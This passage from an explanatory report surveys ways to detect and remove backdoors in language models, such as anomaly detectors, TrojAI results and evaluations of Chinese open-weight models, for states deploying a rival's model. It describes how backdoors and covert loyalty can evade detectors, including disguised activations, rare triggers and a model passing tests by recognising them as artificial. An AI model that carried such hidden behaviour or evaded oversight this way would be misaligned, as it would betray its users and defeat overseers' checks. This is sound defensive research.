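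Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distilling from an existing teacher gives a better model than ordinary pretraining, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that point, a state with enough data and chips would get a model at least as good by training its own, and that model could not inherit the rival's backdoor.

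## Flagging unusual internal computation

Instead of replacing a suspect model, a defender can run it unmodified and monitor how it computes each answer. This approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, flags answers that come from an unusual internal process, even if the answers themselves look fine. It requires white-box access because the defender must inspect the computation between input and output.

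Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains it with a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. In the trusted data, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the model still predicts a picture of a diamond, but the picture has a different cause. A defender who knew how the model normally comes to predict a diamond could check whether the same explanation applies to the new prediction.

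The same reasoning applies to Eve's tax model. It normally passes a filing because the numbers are consistent, but it can produce the same output because the filer is on Eve's secret list.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Christiano and Xu instead look for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. They proposed backdoors as a test problem because the researcher who plants one knows which mechanism produced each answer. They also expected flagging a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without such an input.

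However, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation in 2022. The methods that follow replace explanations with something easier to measure.

### The depth of a decision tree

This kind of flagging provably works for decision trees. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of different tests on the path to it. The defense in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* rejects any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. It takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no inputs besides the one being checked.

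Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves, each question is about one bit of the input, and all inputs are equally likely. Then a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs reach a given leaf at depth $k$. Each leaf beyond depth 20 receives at most $2^{-21}$ of inputs, so together these leaves receive less than 0.05%.

Now suppose an attacker changes the tree's answer on a trigger and on at most one input in $2^{60}$ overall. Let the trigger's leaf have depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the altered one. The two paths together ask at most $d+d^*$ different questions. Any input with the same answers to those questions reaches the same two leaves, so the attacker has changed the output for all such inputs. Therefore

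$$2^{-(d+d^*)}\le 2^{-60},\qquad\text{or}\qquad d+d^*\ge 60.$$

If the original leaf was at depth 20 or less, the new one must be at depth 40 or more. A defender who flags every input that reaches a leaf at depth 40 or more will miss fewer than 0.05% of random triggers and raise a false alarm on less than one ordinary input in a billion.

The defense works because a backdoor that affects almost no inputs has to check many features of the input, and in a tree these checks all lie along one path. The defense relies on the rule in ARC's game that the trigger is chosen at random. If Eve could choose it, she could pick an input whose original leaf was at depth 30 and put the altered leaf at the same depth, well short of the cutoff.

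### A formula in which every gate looks normal

A defender might try something similar with a Boolean formula, which combines bits using AND and OR gates. For each gate, the defender could check how often the incoming pair of values would occur on random inputs, and raise an alarm if the pair is rare.

Thomas Read, who worked with the ARC researchers, found a backdoor that defeats this test. Write AND as multiplication and OR as $\vee$. With four input bits, the clean function is $f=x_4x_3$ and the backdoored one is

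$$f^*=\big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

The clean function and the backdoored formula disagree only on the input 1110. The clean function outputs 0 because $x_4$ is 0, while the backdoored formula passes the 1 from $x_1$ through each gate in turn and outputs 1.

The pattern extends to any number of bits. With 60 bits, the trigger is one input in $2^{60}$. Yet each possible pair of values reaches every gate on at least one in eight random inputs, so no gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

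Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula,

$$f^*=x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1}\;\vee\;x_nx_{n-1}.$$

The first part equals 1 only if the first $n-1$ bits are all 1. For 60 bits this happens on one random input in $2^{59}$, so the test would now catch the trigger. The same rare condition was in the original formula, but spread over many gates that each looked normal.

A defender could therefore rewrite a formula before testing it. Nobody knows a comparable way to rewrite a trained neural network, so a detector that examines the network's parts one by one may miss an unusual combination of them.

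### Distance from normal activations

The simplest detectors for real networks look for such combinations statistically. The defender runs trusted inputs through the model, records the activations at some layer, and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A new input with activations $a$ gets the score

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, resembles ordinary distance but gives more weight to shifts in directions where the trusted inputs vary little. The defender needs a set of trusted inputs and only one normal run of the model for each new input.

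EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this and many related methods on "quirky" language models. It trained the models to answer questions as accurately as possible if the prompt named Alice, but to use a flawed rule if the prompt named Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so you can't reliably tell which process the model used by checking its answers. EleutherAI trained the detector on easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could pick out Bob's questions from a set of hard ones.

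The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In December 2023, EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95 across its sets of questions.

That test was too easy, because a detector could succeed just by flagging any question without the name "Alice". EleutherAI then introduced many names for each character and used different ones in the trusted data and the test. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87, and a detector that could process the whole batch of unlabeled test questions at once averaged 0.94. Scores were almost perfect on most sets of questions, but every method did poorly on science questions and on judging sentiment.

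*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports worse results on Llama 3.1 8B, where the batch detector averaged only 0.79. The detectors still did well on arithmetic questions, but average scores on all other sets were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well across all models and tasks.

EleutherAI attributed much of the difference to the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, which was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Llama's two ways of answering were also less distinct, but its quirky behavior was still unmistakable. EleutherAI concluded that its methods do not reliably detect some practically important anomalies that models can develop, and it put the work aside.

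Johnston and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, models of the full distribution of activations, and estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer, but these more elaborate measurements did not solve the problem. Most of these detectors did well on the same sets of questions and badly on the same others. Quirky models are an imperfect substitute for backdoored ones because nobody designed them to evade detection, which makes the failures on Llama more worrying.

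### Directions added by fine-tuning

Detectors based on trusted inputs depend on how well those inputs cover normal behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid this by comparing the suspect model with the base model from which the developer made it. Companies often turn a base model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, and an attacker can plant a backdoor at the same stage. For each weight matrix, the defender calculates

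$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

WeightWatch uses singular value decomposition to break $\Delta W$ into separate directions and rank them by how strongly they change the layer's output. It takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

As prompts arrive, the defender measures how closely the activations for each token line up with each direction and tracks the highest and lowest values so far. A prompt that produces a value outside any of these ranges raises an alarm. The defender doesn't need examples of triggers or the fine-tuning data.

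After $n-1$ ordinary prompts, the probability of a false alarm on the next one, with $t$ directions, is at most

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^{2t}\approx\frac{2t}{n}.$$

Each direction has about a $1/n$ chance of reaching a new high and the same chance of reaching a new low. With 1,280 directions, it takes about 255,000 prompts to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%.

In tests on 13 backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions the first time the trigger appeared, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary prompts. But it then widens its ranges to include the flagged prompt, so a defender who dismisses the first alarm may not get another when a second prompt contains the same trigger.

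The method also requires a clean base model. If the developer planted the backdoor before fine-tuning, both models contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. When Zhong and Raghunathan analyzed the suspect model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Training a reference model to match

A defender without the original base model can train another model for comparison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from a different family. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match those of the suspect model. If $h_\ell^{s}(x)$ and $h_\ell^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and reference models at layer $\ell$, training minimizes the average over these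 prompts of

$$\sum_\ell\left\|h_\ell^{r}(x)-h_\ell^{s}(x)\right\|^2.$$

As in distillation, the prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal computation but not its hidden behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues then keep both models and look for prompts on which their activations differ.

In tests on eight backdoored models, triggered prompts averaged between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on one version of the score. Prompts that only resembled the trigger often scored above ordinary ones too, but by much less. One backdoor, for example, fired when the user gushed about Harry Potter, and milder mentions of the books also raised the score.

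This spillover can help a defender who does not know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by how much the two models differed on them. They graded the top ten groups in each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. A defender could read the top prompts, guess the trigger and use one of the removal methods that require knowing it.

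The method failed on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, a Chinese model. None of the relevant groups reached the top ten, and prompts on the censored topics scored less than two standard deviations above normal. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attack designed to evade their method, but it could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack, and the attacker did not know which prompts the defender would use.

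### Whether trusted examples account for an answer

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) examines how small changes to a model's weights affect its outputs, instead of comparing activations. If a model recognizes two airplanes by their wings, a weight change that makes it worse at detecting wings should hurt its performance on both. If it labels a third picture "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger, the same change should have little effect on that answer.

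The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a set $D_T$ of trusted, labeled examples that the model handles normally.
2. Create many slightly altered copies of the model. A random walk through nearby weights produces them, with a pull toward the original weights $w^*$ and toward weights that perform well.
3. Record the loss $\ell(z_i;w)$ of each copy $w$ on each trusted example $z_i$. The loss measures how far the copy is from giving the expected answer.
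4. Run the new input $x$ through the original model and note its answer $\hat y$. Then record each copy's loss on $x$, treating $\hat y$ as the expected answer.
5. Measure how closely the losses on $x$ rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, and flag $x$ if the connection is weak.

The score is

$$\text{Det}(x)=\underset{z_i\in D_T}{\text{Agg}}\;\text{Cov}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

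where the copies $w$ come from the distribution

$$p(w)\propto e^{-\beta L(w)}\;\mathcal N(w;\,w^*,\,\gamma^{-1}I).$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how much weight it gives to the copies performing well and staying close to the original. Agg combines the results for all the trusted examples, most simply by averaging them. For images, averaging within each category and taking the highest average often works better, because a normal picture only has to resemble examples of one category.

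Lyons Keenan and colleagues usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely from copy to copy, which can make the covariance large even when the connection is weak. The defender doesn't need to know the correct answer for $x$, since step 4 uses the model's own answer.

A rough calculation shows why this should separate triggers from normal inputs. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs $z$ and $z'$ is approximately

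$$\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z').$$

Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ shows which weight changes matter most for one input. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted data rises as the weights change in each direction. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged, so it should depend mostly on weight directions that barely affect those answers. If the trigger and the trusted examples depended on entirely separate directions, the expression would be zero. In real networks the directions overlap somewhat, so the defender has to look for a low correlation instead of none.

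#### Results on images and text

For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a rating that combines the fall in the attack success rate with the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(1+\text{fall in attack success}-\text{loss of accuracy}\big).$$

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores 0.93. The method also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset when the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense.

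When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the images, the method scored 0.63 and the best earlier defense 0.59, so neither helped much. The ratings are also somewhat optimistic because, for each detector that needed a cutoff, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the highest rating. A real defender could not do this without triggered inputs.

The results for language models were better. The table below gives them as AUROC scores. The simple backdoor responds to a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual one responds when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. In the last case, the attacker trained the model to disguise its activations.

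| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, simple | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2-2B, contextual | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2-2B, disguised | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The contextual backdoor is probably the most informative case. The model must infer the user's job from ordinary text, so there is no odd string to detect, and Mahalanobis distance does barely better than chance. The disguised model is a less demanding test of functional attribution, because its attacker was trying to fool detectors that use activations.

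The method requires a lot of computation because each new input has to run through every altered copy. A defender with 100 copies would do about 100 times the work of answering normally. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that needs little computation, then applying their own method only to the inputs it flags. The defender also needs trusted examples that the model answers for normal reasons, and confirming those reasons is harder than confirming that an answer is correct. A few mistakes may not matter much, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. Nobody has yet shown how well the method scales to much larger models.

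### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

All these methods assume that a backdoor makes the model compute something unusual. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied backdoors that Gaperon's developers had planted in its 1-, 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German.

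Lasnier and colleagues looked for the components that carry out the switch to foreign text, focusing on attention heads, which move information between words. They gave the model a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They then searched in a similar way for the heads that matter when a prompt is already in French or German. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases. Two unrelated sets would almost never share even three.

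The backdoor therefore seems to work largely through components that the model already uses for French and German, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar components could miss it. Lasnier and colleagues studied only harmless changes of language and leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

A backdoor that shares components with normal behavior can still produce an unusual computation as a whole. For example, the heads that produce French do not usually become active in the middle of an English text. The model also has to recognize the trigger, and Lasnier and colleagues found that this happens in the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. Read's formula likewise combines normal parts in an abnormal way. A detector that considers many layers together is more likely to catch such backdoors than one that examines each component separately.

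An attacker can also train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal, which weakens detectors that rely on activations.

Every detector relies on some assumption about the attacker. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) considered a defender who knows exactly what clean data looks like and has to decide whether someone poisoned a training set. They proved that if the data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible values is finite, the training set the defender needs grows with that number. Suppose each record consists of 100 yes-or-no entries, and clean and poisoned records may overlap by up to half. By their formula, an error rate of 10% then requires at least about $10^{15}$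 records.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that work against particular kinds of attack. Functional attribution, for instance, relies on the assumption that backdoors depend on weights that matter little for ordinary answers. A defender should ask how hard it would be for an attacker to make that assumption false.

### ARC's program and its critics

ARC is aiming for something more general than these detectors. It wants explanations of a network's behavior precise enough for a program to check whether they cover a new case. ARC admitted in its 2022 post that finding such explanations for real networks might be impossible.

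One difficulty is that a backdoor may run all the time. Eve's model could check every filing against her secret list, which would make the check part of its normal computation. ARC considered a similar problem in 2022, that of a model that decides afresh on each input whether to be honest. Its answer was to look at what makes the outputs vary. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for a filing and $\mathbb E[f]$ the average score on trusted data. For a new filing $x^*$, the defender asks how much of the difference

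$$f(x^*)-\mathbb E[f]$$

comes from the factors that normally make scores differ. On trusted filings, the check against Eve's list always comes out negative, so the differences in score come from the numbers. On the filing of one of Eve's clients, the difference comes from the check. This would solve the problem if ARC could carry out the calculation for a large network.

Harmless inputs of a new kind are harder to deal with. If Congress creates a new tax credit, the first filings that claim it may cause the model to perform computations that never occurred on trusted data. A narrow definition of "the normal reason" would make the defender flag all of these filings, while a broad one would let some triggers pass. ARC is right that a model can handle unusual inputs normally, but this does not determine how broad the definition should be.

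Some of ARC's later work addresses the related task of estimating how likely a model is to do something catastrophic when such behavior is too rare to show up in tests. The idea is to calculate the probability from the model's structure instead of waiting for an example. *Where did D go?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, credits ARC with mathematical progress on simple cases, including networks with random weights and some with two layers, but objects that all these results fix the distribution of inputs in advance.

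An attacker may know something about real use that the tester doesn't. For example, the sensors in a deployed system might report four significant figures, while those on the test bench report three. A backdoor could respond only to a particular fourth digit, and a calculation based on the test inputs would miss it. According to the critique, ARC has conceded that accuracy on inputs an attacker chooses is "too much to ask for".

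Run-time flagging suffers less from this problem because the defender has the actual input. But a detector trained on three-digit readings might treat every four-digit reading as an anomaly. According to the critique, ARC's approach also has an advantage, because a correct explanation might expose a dangerous mechanism that no test input had activated, and so show the defender which part of the model to edit.

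ARC is continuing with the program. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's returning executive director calls the work "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

### False alarms

Rare triggers cause the same problem here as for the learn-and-vote defense. If ten of a million inputs contain triggers, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real even if it catches all ten triggers. At five minutes per alarm, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to check them all.

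For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A defender would have to run about 300,000 ordinary inputs without a single alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at such low rates. The table shows how many of the ten triggers a detector would catch on average if its scores for normal and triggered inputs followed bell curves of equal width.

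| AUROC | Triggers caught with 10,000 false alarms | Triggers caught with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.87 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, and a few extreme values can change these numbers considerably. Under the bell-curve assumption, the average of 0.95 that EleutherAI reported in 2023 would correspond to catching half the triggers with 10,000 false alarms per million inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention 5% as a possible false-alarm rate for real use, which would mean 50,000 per million. The decision-tree defense has a false-alarm rate below one in a billion, but only because trees are so simple.

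False-alarm rates on clean models are also hard to find. Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers test almost all backdoor defenses only on backdoored models.

Combining detectors can help if they make different mistakes. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of inputs and catch 90% of triggers, and their errors are independent, requiring both to flag an input would reduce false alarms to 0.01% of inputs and the share of triggers caught to 81%. But independence is a strong assumption. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of two of their activation-based detectors. Pairing one of these with functional attribution looks more promising because the two methods measure different things, though Lyons Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the two methods' errors overlap.

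A defender can also collect inputs and examine them together, since uses of the same trigger tend to resemble one another. This raised the average rating of functional attribution on images from 0.93 to 0.97. However, the defender has to wait for a full batch, and the method would help little against a trigger used only once.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the defender handles flagged answers. A system that withholds all of them needs no human reviewers but loses 1% of its ordinary answers. If it catches each trigger with probability one half, an attacker who tries ten times will almost certainly succeed at least once. The chance that none of the ten attempts is flagged is only about 0.1%, but the defender learns of the attack only if someone recognizes a real trigger among thousands of false alarms.

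## Using weights that a rival state has released

A verifying state is in its strongest position when the rival's developer has published the model's weights, because the state can then run the model on its own machines. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models.

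### What the state has and what it lacks

A state that has the weights can observe the model's activations, alter the model and test it as often as it likes without the developer knowing. The developer cannot change the state's copy or adapt its answers based on who is testing it. The model is therefore a fixed function, which the guarantees for smoothing and random queries require.

The state using the weights also decides which text reaches the model and whether the model can contact outside servers. CAISI, for instance, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. An attacker would have to get a trigger past such controls, perhaps in a web page or email that the model reads, unless the trigger is something that doesn't need to be delivered, such as the current year.

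The state using the weights does not have the training data. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a model card for a leading Chinese model, lists the source of the training data as "Undisclosed". DeepSeek has revealed a little more about the data for its V3 model, but according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it does not separate data it crawled itself from existing public datasets.

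The state also has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Some developers publish the base model too, but comparing it with the fine-tuned model could expose only a backdoor added during fine-tuning. The state also has no example of the trigger, so it can't edit out the backdoor's direction or test whether a removal procedure worked.

Publishing the weights constrains the attacker. Every user has the same copy, so any user who sets off the trigger by accident could expose the backdoor, and anyone could then study it. A careful attacker would therefore choose a very rare trigger, which ordinary testing is least likely to find.

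### What governments have tested

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to work with national security agencies on the risks of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it. CAISI has since published several evaluations of Chinese models:

| Models | Published | What the testers examined |
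|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, agent hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks, safeguards |

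None of these publications reports a search for backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* restated CAISI's task in September 2025, mentioning security vulnerabilities and foreign influence but dropping the reference to backdoors. Intelligence agencies may have searched for backdoors in secret.

The security tests address a different danger. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and tries to make the model follow them. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. DeepSeek's model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Anyone can exploit these weaknesses, which probably reflect less effort on safety.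 A backdoored model could do well on the same tests. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but that result gives no evidence about whether Z.ai planted a secret trigger.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was also limited by its timing, since it appeared on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the weights. Early testing is useful for judging what a model can do, but anyone looking for a backdoor needs to examine the weights that people will download.

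### The TrojAI program

The US government has studied backdoors through TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

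The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. The best such detectors usually distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.9. In 2024, two teams reached 1.00 on a set of language models.

One of the winning methods, BAIT, searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. If an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and looks for continuations that are unusually likely across many ordinary prompts. On 125 language models, its average score was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from trigger searches.

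The perfect scores apply only to backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, because the organizers had included no others. When they later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about chance. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a low success rate, especially if it makes the backdoor harder to find. BAIT would also struggle with a backdoor that has no fixed output, such as one that adds a different flaw to each program.

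Detectors often did poorly on models unlike those they had been developed on, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate. Reese and colleagues also say more work is needed on language models with more than 7 billion parameters. According to *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights*, Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, about 140 times that number.

TrojAI also tested ways to make backdoors harmless. The organizers scored each method by its fidelity,

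$$\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0},$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the accuracies on normal inputs. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1. On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored only 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of 51%. A method that rejected suspicious inputs scored 0.79, and one that corrected the model's activations scored at least 0.94.

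The last two methods learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. A verifying state has one very large model and no such collection. It could plant backdoors in copies of that model, but it would be training its defense on guesses about what backdoor the rival might have planted.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of backdoors is still an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. They also found that clean models can develop "natural" backdoors by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, so finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

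### Insecure code after political prompts

That ambiguity affects the best-known public evidence against a Chinese model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even though the topics were irrelevant to the programming tasks.

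According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the security company gave the model 50 tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. The Hacker News (2025) reports that 19% of the programs had vulnerabilities when the prompt had no trigger words, and 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rise is 8 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

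Each set of words was tested 250 times, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. The worst of 121 sets could reach around 60 by chance alone, so part of the gap may come from singling out a high result. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because references to Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to worse code.

DeepSeek may not have intended this. VentureBeat connects the effect to political censorship built into the model's weights. A model that has learned to treat certain groups as objectionable might also do worse work for them, even if no one trained it to write insecure code. Unusual details in a prompt could also make the model imitate a less careful programmer.

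Deliberate sabotage seems unlikely, because these are among the first words a suspicious tester would try, and an attacker would gain little from an 8-point rise in flaws that are already common. A government could not reasonably present these figures as proof that its rival had planted a backdoor. For a Tibetan organization using the model, however, the code is equally insecure whatever the cause.

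### Loyalty without a trigger

A developer could also make a model that favors the developer or its government in general, with no rare trigger. This is not strictly a backdoor, but it could do as much harm. Such a model might give slightly worse advice to the rival state's opponents, or overlook flaws in their software when an opportunity arose.

The developer would not need to specify these actions, because a capable model can already identify its government and what that government wants. Training might only have to make the model inclined to help. How much training that would take is an open question, but making a model pursue a goal sensibly in unfamiliar situations is probably harder than training it to react to a password.

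Chinese models show an open political tilt. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused DeepSeek of using a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information". CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. Repeating propaganda is very different from secretly working for a government, and testers can measure it by asking the model questions.

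Most backdoor defenses would miss a subtler loyalty. Smoothing would not help, because this loyalty does not depend on a small change to the input. A detector that learns normal behavior from the suspect model would learn the loyalty as normal. The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues exposed several planted behaviors but failed on political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

Distillation can pass the tilt on, because the student copies ordinary answers that contain it. Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-4.1 acquired a preference for the United Kingdom from text written by a Gemma model that favored the country, even after they had removed every explicit reference to it. A preference is much simpler than a strategy for serving a foreign government, but the result is a reason not to rely on a student from another model family to keep the tilt out.

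Recomputing answers from random queries would still work on the tasks it suits, but those do not include writing code or giving advice.

The state does at least know whom the model would be loyal to. It can give the model the same task many times, changing only who benefits, and have graders compare the results without knowing which version they are reading. If 19% of programs normally contain a flaw, the state would need about 6,300 programs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%. Generating the programs costs little, but the state needs a grader it trusts.

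A model that helps its maker only when its actions would have real consequences could pass this test by detecting that the tasks are artificial. It would still have to evaluate, at least briefly, whether to act. That might leave traces in its activations, but nobody has a reliable way to find them.

### Choosing methods

The protection the state needs depends on what it wants the model to do. Isolation is worthwhile for every use and costs little beyond ordinary hosting. The state should block outside connections the task does not require, limit what the model can do without approval, and record every input and output so that investigators can replay a suspect prompt on the original weights if something goes wrong.

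The next step is to screen the model for backdoors that are easy to find. List prices for a comparable model give a rough idea of the cost. DeepSeek charged \$1.74 per million input tokens and \$3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, according to CAISI (2026). At those prices, a BAIT-style search would cost about \$800 if it tried 160,000 first words on 20 prompts of 100 tokens each and generated 20 tokens every time. Even if a thorough search cost ten times as much, a state could easily afford it. A hit would justify a closer look, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model has no carefully hidden backdoor.

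The state can then retrain the model to weaken backdoors it has not found. Planting and removing dummy backdoors suits this case because it requires neither the trigger nor the original training data. The procedure took Iwahana and colleagues less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 processor-hours for each dummy, and the work would have to be split across many processors. The state must guess what the backdoor does, so it should use several dummies for the behaviors it fears most, such as leaking secrets or writing insecure code. It should also check how much ability the model loses. Pruning is a poor choice because it can damage even a clean model.

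Run-time detectors should come after retraining, because changing the weights also changes which activations are normal. Mahalanobis distance adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer, so the state can apply it to every prompt. Functional attribution is far more expensive. Take a million requests, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer:

| What the state runs | Approximate cost |
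|---|---|
| The model alone | \$5,000 |
| Functional attribution on the 5% most suspicious requests as well | \$23,000 |
| Functional attribution on every request as well | \$350,000 |

These figures assume 100 altered copies and use the input price for reading each request and answer. At one byte per parameter, the copies of a trillion-parameter model would also take up 100 terabytes. Reese and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with an inexpensive filter in front of a more accurate method. If the filter misses a trigger, however, the second method never examines it. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on one context-dependent backdoor, so for the most sensitive work the state should pay to check every request with the second method.

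Distillation into a new model is the most expensive option. Having the suspect model write 1.7 trillion tokens, the amount used for the Apertus students, would cost about \$6 million at DeepSeek's output price, not counting training. Generating about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly what DeepSeek used to distill R1 according to its own data statistics, would cost only about \$15,000, but the student would already have to be a capable and trusted model. TrojAI's researchers distilled several students from one suspect model and tested statistically for differences between the students and the original, which helped to reveal backdoors without a large collection of other models. A state already paying for distillation could add this test.

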